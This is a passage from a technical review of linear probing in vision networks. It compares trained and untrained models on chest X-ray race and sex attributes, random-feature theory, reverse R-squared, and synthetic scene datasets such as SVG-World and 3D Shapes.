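A new last layer can predict race from features that the original layer doesn't use, so Glocker and colleagues also looked at the directions in which the features vary most. In the disease network, the first of these directions separated healthy from sick patients but did not clearly separate them by race or sex. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network uses race. However, its output for pleural effusion differed between Black and White patients even in the resampled test set, and they warn that plots can miss weak relationships.

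Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, altered the features instead. They took features from six pretrained networks, two of them supervised classifiers, for 230,697 scans in MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the features that a linear regression could predict from that attribute. They then refitted the disease classifier and recorded how much its AUC fell, averaged over ten findings.

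| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Fall in disease AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes to decode, but removing it caused by far the largest fall in performance. Across 24 attributes, how strongly an attribute was statistically associated with the finding explained about half the variation in the size of this fall, while decodability predicted it poorly. This is consistent with heart failure having visible effects on the chest that overlap with the findings.

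The tiny figure for race shows that linear information about race adds almost nothing to average accuracy. A classifier could still treat the groups differently, because a moderate shift in one group's scores barely changes the AUC. For example, a classifier whose scores for sick and healthy patients are 1.6 standard deviations apart has an AUC of 0.87. If Black patients are a fifth of all patients, raising all their scores by 0.3 standard deviations changes the AUC by less than 0.002. But at a threshold that gives everyone else 20% false positives, Black patients would now have 29%. Kim and colleagues also found that a small neural network could still decode race from the features with an AUC of 0.91 after the linear information was removed.

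Two further studies compare how strongly networks encode an attribute with how unfair their predictions are. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes measuring the correlation between the two across models. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that age, race and sex can be predicted from the features of disease classifiers for X-rays, eyes and skin. Given the ImageNet row in the table by Glocker and colleagues, such findings reveal little about what disease training adds without a comparison network.

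### Three versions of one training set

The cleanest way to test whether a confound changes a network is to train it with and without the confound. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) did this for image lightness and, in a parallel study, for watermarks. The change in lightness depended on the class in the confounded training set and was unrelated to it in the balanced set. The baseline training set had no change in lightness, which was introduced only at test time.

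They examined popular attribution methods rather than probes. These methods score each part of an image by its supposed influence on the answer, and the test measured how much importance they gave to the lightness channel or the watermarked area. In the watermark study, 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures had the mark in the confounded set, and half of each had it in the balanced set. A network trained on the confounded set had an AUC of 0.92 on similar images but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so it clearly used the watermark. Yet the attribution methods highlighted the watermark almost as much in networks trained on the other two sets.

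The results therefore don't show whether lightness is decodable, but the design would suit a probing experiment. One could fit the same lightness probe to all three networks, using one balanced set of test images. If training enhances useful attributes in photographs as it did in Trifeature, lightness should be easiest to decode from the confounded network.

### The costs of joint balancing

The rarest combination of attributes limits the size of a balanced subset. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a fully balanced subset has 224 of the original 4,795. CelebA has 1,387 blond men, which leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images. Each further attribute divides the groups again. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* uses 480 scans selected from MIMIC-CXR, with equal numbers in every subgroup of sex, age and race. That number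 may also have been kept low because three radiologists had to label the same scans. With 480 images, the standard error of accuracy on a two-way label is 2.3 percentage points at chance, even if cross-validation tests on every image.

Weighting the groups instead of discarding images saves only part of the data. If four groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_4$ each get the same total weight, a weighted average is about as precise as an unweighted one over

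$$\frac{16}{1/n_1 + 1/n_2 + 1/n_3 + 1/n_4}$$

images. For the Waterbirds training set this is about 650, three times as many as the balanced subset but far fewer than 4,795. Weighting can also fail to balance the probe at all. If a flat boundary separates the training images perfectly and the penalty is very weak, logistic regression ends up close to the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights. Kirichenko and colleagues stress this practical difference: discarding images until the groups are equal made classifiers robust, while sampling the rare groups more often did not.

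Images of rare combinations used to fit a probe also have to be kept out of the network's training. On CelebA, refitting the head on balanced images from the network's own training set gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, compared with 88.3% for validation images. The network may produce unusually clear features for pictures of blond men it has already fitted, so a probe trained on those features does worse on other blond men.

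Some datasets lack certain combinations of class and attribute. In CXR-14, another collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, the tube that treats it. Izmailov and colleagues knew of no healthy patient in the collection with a drain, and resampling or weighting cannot fill an empty group. One could still probe for the drain among sick patients only (the validation set has 300 with a drain and 204 without), but the result would not show whether the probe also works on healthy lungs.

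Even perfect balancing covers only recorded variables. Gichoya and colleagues tested several possible confounds for race and found them too weak to explain their results. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. For breast X-rays, age and tissue density together gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the images. Such tests cannot rule out unrecorded differences, for example in equipment or in how staff position patients. The records can also be wrong. Glocker and colleagues point out that resampling cannot correct for systematic misdiagnosis of one group. If doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients, the true rates will still differ after balancing by recorded diagnosis.

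## Why untrained networks can also be decoded

In the chest X-ray study by Glocker and colleagues, a linear readout of features from a network with random weights distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.67. Probes on untrained networks also decoded colour in the Trifeature dataset and the "darker" label in ImageNet-X. This is possible because a network with random weights still computes hundreds or thousands of different functions of the image, and a weighted sum of enough different functions can approximate almost any smooth target.

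In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht (2007) used this fact to speed up kernel machines, an older kind of nonlinear model that compares each new example with the training examples. They passed each input $x$ through a few hundred random waves, such as $\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega \cdot x + b)$ with $\omega$ and $b$ drawn at random, and fitted only a linear model to the results. On the Adult dataset, this method misclassified 14.9% of test examples, compared with 15.1% for an exact kernel machine. On Forest Cover, the error rates were 11.6% and 2.2%, respectively. The random waves did well on tasks that mostly require smooth interpolation between examples, and worse on tasks that require memorising them.

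### How many random features are enough

Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this result for probes. Let $\psi_\omega(x)$ be a feature with random weights $\omega$, and draw $d$ such features independently. If

$$d \ge \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\varepsilon\,\delta},$$

then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, some linear map of the $d$ features reproduces $k$ factors of the image with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, summed over the factors. $K$ is the largest size that any feature can reach. $R$ measures how hard the factors are to build from these features, and it is large for a factor that changes sharply between similar images.

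The proof is an averaging argument. Suppose that a factor $z(x)$ equals an average over all possible random features, each with its own weight $\beta(\omega)$:

$$z(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)^2\right] \le R^2.$$

For example, if the features are $\sqrt{2}\cos(x + b)$ with $b$ uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, the weights $-\sqrt{2}\sin b$ give an average of exactly $\sin x$. A network has only $d$ of the possible features, so the best it can do with these weights is the sample average

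$$\hat{z}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \beta(\omega_i)\,\psi_{\omega_i}(x).$$

This is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe can compute it. For any one image, the $d$ terms are independent and their mean is $z(x)$, so the expected squared error is at most $K^2R^2/d$. Summed over $k$ factors, the expected squared error is at most $kK^2R^2/d$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds $1/\delta$ times its mean with probability at most $\delta$, and the bound follows.

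As a worked example, take 12 factors that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Each has a variance of 1/12, so together they have a variance of 1, and an error of 0.1 corresponds to an average $R^2$ of 0.9. For the cosine waves, $K^2 = 2$. With $R = 1$ and a 5% risk of an unlucky draw, the bound is

$$d \ge \frac{12 \times 2 \times 1}{0.1 \times 0.05} = 4{,}800.$$

The result depends heavily on $R$. Let $D$ be the root-mean-square difference between the random features of two images. If a factor differs by $\Delta$ between the two images, $R$ must be at least $\Delta / D$. Moving a small object across the picture changes few pixels, so $D$ might be only 0.1 while the object's position changes by 1. Then $R$ is at least 10, and the bound rises to 480,000 features. Factors that describe small objects should therefore be harder to decode from random features than factors that describe large ones.

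The number of features in the bound is sufficient but usually far more than necessary. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), by the same two researchers, shows that if the weights $\beta$ are bounded, a factor of about $(1 + \sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})^2$ can replace $1/\delta$. For a risk of one in a thousand, the factor is about 22 instead of 1,000. The paper's bound also has a term that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training images, because the probe may have too few images to find a good readout even if one exists.

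### A simulation with two factors

Kutluozen and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data for which they knew every factor. They drew two latents uniformly between −1 and 1 and used 256 fixed random cosine waves to turn each pair into an "image" of 256 numbers. They fed these images into small networks between 4 and 1,024 units wide, some trained to output the latents through a linear readout and others left untrained.

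The untrained networks' forward $R^2$ approached 1 at a width of about 100, but for cosine features with $R = 1$, the bound would require 12,000 features to guarantee an $R^2$ of 0.99 here. The averaging argument sets each feature's weight independently, whereas a fitted probe can use one feature to cancel the error of another. The simulation is also an easy case because only two things vary in the input, and the 256 waves probably make both linearly readable before the network does anything.

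At a width of 1,024, forward $R^2$ no longer separated the trained networks from the untrained ones, but reverse $R^2$, the share of variance in the features that the latents explain, still did. The last column of the table shows $R^2$ for a probe fitted to latents near the centre of the square and tested on those further out.

| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Outside the fitted range |
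|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.786 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

Weight decay penalizes large weights. If the latents caused little of the variance in the features, the readout would need large weights to recover them, so the penalty pushes the network to make the latents cause more of that variance. The network did not get its high score by becoming linear. The 2,000 test points produced about 1,988 different patterns of active and inactive units, while a linear network would produce only one.

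A linear function of the latents explains about 25% of the variance in the 256 inputs, so the untrained network's score of 0.2 is close to the level already present in its inputs.

### How much of the features the factors explain

The reverse measure comes from neuroscience. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared vision networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The test used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes, and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). Network features explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions. Kutluozen and colleagues replaced the neurons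 with known factors.

To calculate reverse $R^2$, write the features as $f = Az + \mu + e$, where $Az$ is the part that is linear in the factors, $\mu$ is a constant and $e$ is uncorrelated with the factors. Then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)A^\top)}{\operatorname{tr}(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)A^\top) + \operatorname{tr}\mathrm{Cov}(e)}.$$

The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the features, so this is the variance due to the factors divided by the total.

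A simple case shows how far the forward and reverse scores can diverge. Suppose that $k$ features are exact copies of $k$ factors with a variance of 1, and that $M$ further features have a variance of $s^2$ and no correlation with the factors. A linear probe only has to pick out the copies, so forward $R^2$ is 1. Reverse $R^2$ is

$$\frac{k}{k + s^2 M}.$$

With 12 factors among 768 features and $s = 1$, it is 12/768, or 1.6%. If the other 756 features vary only a tenth as much ($s = 0.1$), it rises to 61%. The forward score is perfect in both cases.

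A reverse $R^2$ of 1 is usually out of reach, however good the network. In a linear relation, $r$ independent factors can move the features along at most $r$ directions, and no $r$ directions contain more variance than the top $r$ principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the variances along the principal components, the ceiling is

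$$C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

For features with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 along four components, two factors can explain at most 70% of the variance. A reverse $R^2$ of 35% would be half of that maximum.

Spectral concentration measures whether the factors control the highest-variance directions. It is reverse $R^2$ recomputed on only the top $r$ principal components, each rescaled to a variance of 1. The number of components has to match the number of factors, because $r$ factors can explain at most a fraction $r/m$ of the variance in $m$ rescaled components. With 12 factors and 64 components, for example, even a perfect network could score only 19%.

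Kutluozen and colleagues also test whether a probe fitted to pictures in one visual style works on pictures in another. An accurate probe may depend on details of the style, and changing the style while keeping the layout shows whether it does.

### Cartoon scenes with known positions

The dataset for these tests, SVG-World, consists of computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Twenty numbers determine each scene: a horizontal position and a depth for every figure, and a facing direction and skin hue for each person. The program samples these numbers independently and uniformly. It renders each layout in two styles. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld, and two horses in WestWorld. Each style has 10,000 pictures. The main probes predict the six horizontal positions and six depths.

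Two of the networks, DeiT-B/16 and ResNet-50, are supervised ImageNet classifiers. DeiT-B/16 is a vision transformer the same size as ViT-B/16. The table also includes a probe fitted to the pixels of the pictures after shrinking them to 32 × 32. The last column gives the average correlation between predicted and true positions when the probe is applied to pictures in the other style.

| Features | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Share of ceiling | Correlation in the other style |
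|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B/16, trained | 0.89 | 0.186 | 27% | 0.26 |
| DeiT-B/16, untrained | 0.55 | 0.020 | 4% | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 0.93 | 0.325 | 55% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-50, untrained | 0.95 | 0.220 | 49% | 0.46 |
| Pixels | 0.995 | 0.166 | 42% | not reported |

The untrained ResNet-50 has a slightly higher forward $R^2$ than the trained one, which scores 0.93, and its probe also transfers better to the other style. The trained network's score alone is therefore not strong evidence that learning to classify objects taught it where they are. Training raised ResNet-50's reverse $R^2$ by 0.105, so the positions account for more of the variance in the trained features. For DeiT-B/16, training improved every measure and raised reverse $R^2$ by 0.165. Its spectral concentration rose from 0.02 to 0.23, while ResNet-50's rose only from 0.35 to 0.40.

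The untrained ResNet-50 is an unusual baseline, and Kutluozen and colleagues leave it out of their counts. ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map using averages collected during training. An untrained network has not collected any, so the rescaling does almost nothing. Collecting the averages from the test pictures would fix this, but the baseline would then have learned something from data. An untrained network with working normalisation could score higher or lower than this one.

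The pixels have the highest forward $R^2$. Each figure moves in its own lane in front of a fixed background, so a change in its position changes mostly the same pixels in every picture. The pixels also closely match DeiT-B/16 on reverse $R^2$. Random weights in a transformer seem to scramble position information that is easy to decode from the pixels, and training then produces features that make it easy to decode again. Comparing the trained transformer with only the untrained one would wrongly suggest that training made this information easy to decode for the first time.

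The two architectures also differ in the number of features, 768 for DeiT-B/16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50, and the theory predicts that wider untrained networks are easier to decode. Three sizes of another transformer, DINOv3, fit this prediction. The untrained versions have a forward $R^2$ of 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74 with 384, 768 and 1,024 features. The trained versions' scores barely change (0.86, 0.91 and 0.91), so the apparent benefit of training falls by more than half. The largest version also has more layers, so width may not be the only reason.

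In the trained networks, reverse $R^2$ falls from 0.257 for the smallest to 0.169 for the largest. The positions can be decoded slightly better from larger networks but account for a smaller share of their variance, presumably because larger networks also represent more other information.

### How the probe's penalty distorts the baseline

Kutluozen and colleagues analyzed the middle size, the self-supervised DINOv3-B/16, in the most detail. In their first analysis, the trained network had a forward $R^2$ of 0.88 and the untrained one 0.33, but much of this difference came from the probe.

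The probe was a ridge regression, which minimises

$$\sum_i (z_i - \hat{z}_i)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2.$$

The first analysis fixed the penalty strength $\alpha$ at 1 for both networks. But the features of the untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less total variance. A probe needs larger weights to read a factor from smaller features, and the penalty discourages large weights.

A single feature that encodes a factor perfectly shows the size of the effect. If the feature has variance $v$ and the probe has $n$ training images, ridge regression shrinks its predictions towards the mean by the factor

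$$\frac{nv}{nv + \alpha}.$$

With 5,000 images, $\alpha = 1$ and $v = 0.001$, the factor is 0.83 and $R^2$ is 0.97. If the variance is 20 times smaller, the factor is 0.2 and $R^2$ drops to 0.36, even though the feature contains the same information.

When the team instead chose $\alpha$ separately for each network by cross-validation, the untrained network's $R^2$ doubled to 0.66, while the trained network's rose only to 0.91, shrinking the gap from 0.55 to 0.25. Baselines on ImageNet-X could have the same problem, because Reizinger and colleagues used scikit-learn's logistic regression, which applies an L2 penalty by default.

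Reverse $R^2$ avoids the problem because the regression now predicts the features. Halving all the features halves the best weights and the errors, so the share of variance explained stays the same. Changing the method moved reverse $R^2$ by at most 0.004. It remained about 0.19 for the trained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.02 for the untrained one.

Some of the forward gap also remains after tuning, mainly for the animals, which are smaller than the people. With the fixed penalty, the untrained network had an average $R^2$ of 0.41 for people's positions and 0.17 for animals', compared with 0.89 and 0.87 after training. One would expect this pattern if small objects need a large $R$.

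The trained network also encodes position in fewer directions. In it, 17 principal components capture 90% of the variance that the positions can predict, compared with 55 to 59 in the untrained networks.

### Moving the probe to another style

For the style test, the team centred each style's features on their own mean to remove any general shift between AquaWorld and WestWorld. They used the average of DINOv3-B/16's patch vectors, with the fixed penalty. Within one style, predicted and true positions had a correlation of 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23. For the animals, the trained network still reached about 0.76, while the untrained one fell to around zero.

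Kutluozen and colleagues consider this the strongest sign that training adds real structure, because the gap between the trained and untrained networks did not shrink when the style changed. But the correlations overstate how well the probe transfers, because they are unaffected by errors of scale. On the network's summary vector, the transferred probe had an $R^2$ of −58.8, far worse than always predicting the mean. After the team used half of the pictures in the new style to rescale the probe's output, $R^2$ was 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, compared with 0.01 and 0.02 for the untrained network.

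Other networks give more mixed results. CLIP, which learned to match photographs with captions, reached a correlation of 0.34 across styles, compared with 0.31 for its untrained version. The untrained ResNet-50 reached 0.46, higher than the trained DeiT-B/16, DINOv2 and CLIP (0.26 to 0.34). The three sizes of trained DINOv3 reached about the same level (0.46 to 0.48) when probed on their summary vectors. The two styles have the same lanes and layout, so crude cues about which part of the picture has changed may carry over between them.

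### Celebrity portraits

The factors are unknown in real photographs, so Kutluozen and colleagues used CelebA's 40 yes-or-no attributes. They compared DINOv3-B/16 and CLIP with untrained versions on 20,000 portraits. Neither network is a supervised classifier, so this test does not directly cover networks like those in the ImageNet-X experiment.

| Features | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
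|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B/16, summary vector | 0.39 | 0.170 | 0.61 | 28% |
| The same, untrained | 0.07 | 0.067 | 0.98 | 7% |
| DINOv3-B/16, averaged patches | 0.41 | 0.245 | 0.68 | 36% |
| The same, untrained | 0.11 | 0.090 | 0.99 | 9% |
| CLIP | 0.41 | 0.192 | 0.69 | 28% |
| The same, untrained | 0.12 | 0.106 | 1.00 | 11% |

The trained networks reach 28 to 36% of the ceiling and the untrained ones 7 to 11%. Part of this difference comes from the ceilings. A common way to count how many directions the features effectively use is the participation ratio,

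$$\frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if the variance is spread evenly over $n$ directions. It is about 2 for the untrained networks and 32 to 48 for the trained ones. Forty attributes could in principle explain nearly everything that happens in two directions, so the untrained networks have a ceiling close to 1. For DINOv3's summary vector, training multiplies raw reverse $R^2$ by 2.5 and the share of the ceiling by 4.

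The forward scores of the untrained networks are probably too low, because the CelebA probes used the fixed penalty. The reverse scores do not have this problem, and they are consistent with spectral concentration, which rises from 0.02 to 0.03 before training to 0.15 to 0.17 after.

### Simple pictures that favour untrained networks

On the standard benchmarks with known factors, the reverse scores mostly show the opposite. Each table cell lists the trained network's score first and the untrained network's second.

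| Dataset | Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.19 | 0.25 / 0.54 |
| dSprites | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 |
| 3D Shapes | ResNet-50 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.08 / 0.39 |
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 |
| MPI3D (realistic) | ResNet-50 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.86 |
| MPI3D (realistic) | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 |

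These pictures show a single object in front of a plain background, so its position, size and colour account for much of the variance in the pixels. On 3D Shapes, the pixels have a reverse $R^2$ of 0.84, compared with 0.17 on SVG-World. An untrained network whose features stay close to the pixels can therefore score highly. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that a high reverse $R^2$ is necessary but not sufficient for a network to represent the world linearly in terms of these factors.

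Dividing by the ceiling changes the conclusion in only one of these six cases, DINOv3-B/16 on MPI3D, where the trained network reaches 53% of its ceiling and the untrained version reaches 42%.

How a factor is coded can affect the result as much as the network does. Hue is circular, so the main analysis coded it as a sine and a cosine. With that coding, training lowered DINOv3's reverse $R^2$ on 3D Shapes by 0.56. With each hue coded as a single number from 0 to 1, training raised the score by 0.08. The change in coding reversed the sign of training's effect in two of six combinations of transformer and dataset.

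The pixel probe on 3D Shapes also suggests that one baseline used in the evidence for the identifiability theorem was probably too weak. Reizinger and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the viewing angle and its prediction from pixels, which made ResNet-18's 0.93 look like a large gain. But the pixel probe of Kutluozen and colleagues has an average $R^2$ of 0.998 over all the factors on held-out pictures, which is impossible unless it also predicts the viewing angle. Evidently, a fixed set of pixel weights can track the angle even when the colours change. The higher score is more credible because a poor fit can easily lower a probe's score, whereas a score of 0.998 on new pictures could hardly be an accident.

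Results on SVG-Faces, an earlier dataset by the same team, show which attributes need training to be decoded well. Each picture shows one smiley face, and 15 numbers control its position, size and colours and the shape of its eyes and mouth. Readouts from an untrained DINOv3-B/16 predicted face position, face size and skin colour as well as readouts from the trained network, with an $R^2$ above 0.85. For the eyes and mouth, the untrained network's $R^2$ never exceeded 0.23, while the trained network's was 0.67 to 0.99.

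The trained network still did better on face size when the probe was tested on sizes outside the range used to fit it, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 against the untrained network's 0.20. Training gave no such advantage for colour. Both networks failed on unfamiliar skin hues, and the untrained one did better on skin saturation throughout.

With two faces in the picture, $R^2$ stayed below about 0.45 for every factor even after training. The untrained network again matched the trained one on position, size and skin colour. A linear probe has to separate one face's attributes from the other's, and it could not do this with either network when the faces could appear anywhere. On SVG-World, the fixed lanes largely remove this difficulty.

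### Factors that a low score can miss

Reverse $R^2$ and spectral concentration measure how much of the variance a factor explains, so both can be low for a factor that the network encodes perfectly. Suppose one of 100 features is an exact copy of the image's brightness, with a variance of 0.01, and the other 99 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to brightness. Reverse $R^2$ for brightness is then about 0.0001, or 1% of its ceiling. A probe can still read brightness without error, and so can the classification head, by giving that feature a weight ten times as large.

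Curved encodings also score low. Take a single latent $z$, uniform between −1 and 1, and a network with two features, $z$ and $3z^2$. Both features depend only on $z$, and a probe can recover $z$ exactly from the first. But $z^2$ is uncorrelated with $z$, so reverse $R^2$ is only 29%. The second feature has the larger variance, so it is the top principal component and spectral concentration is zero.

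Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They suggest finding factors with little variance through style transfer or sparse autoencoders, which break features down into many rarely active directions. They suggest measures of intrinsic dimension for curved encodings. A low score shows only that the chosen factors do not linearly dominate the features.

They also see little reason to expect such dominance in a network that serves many purposes. The same goes for a supervised classifier, since most of the variance in its features should reflect class.
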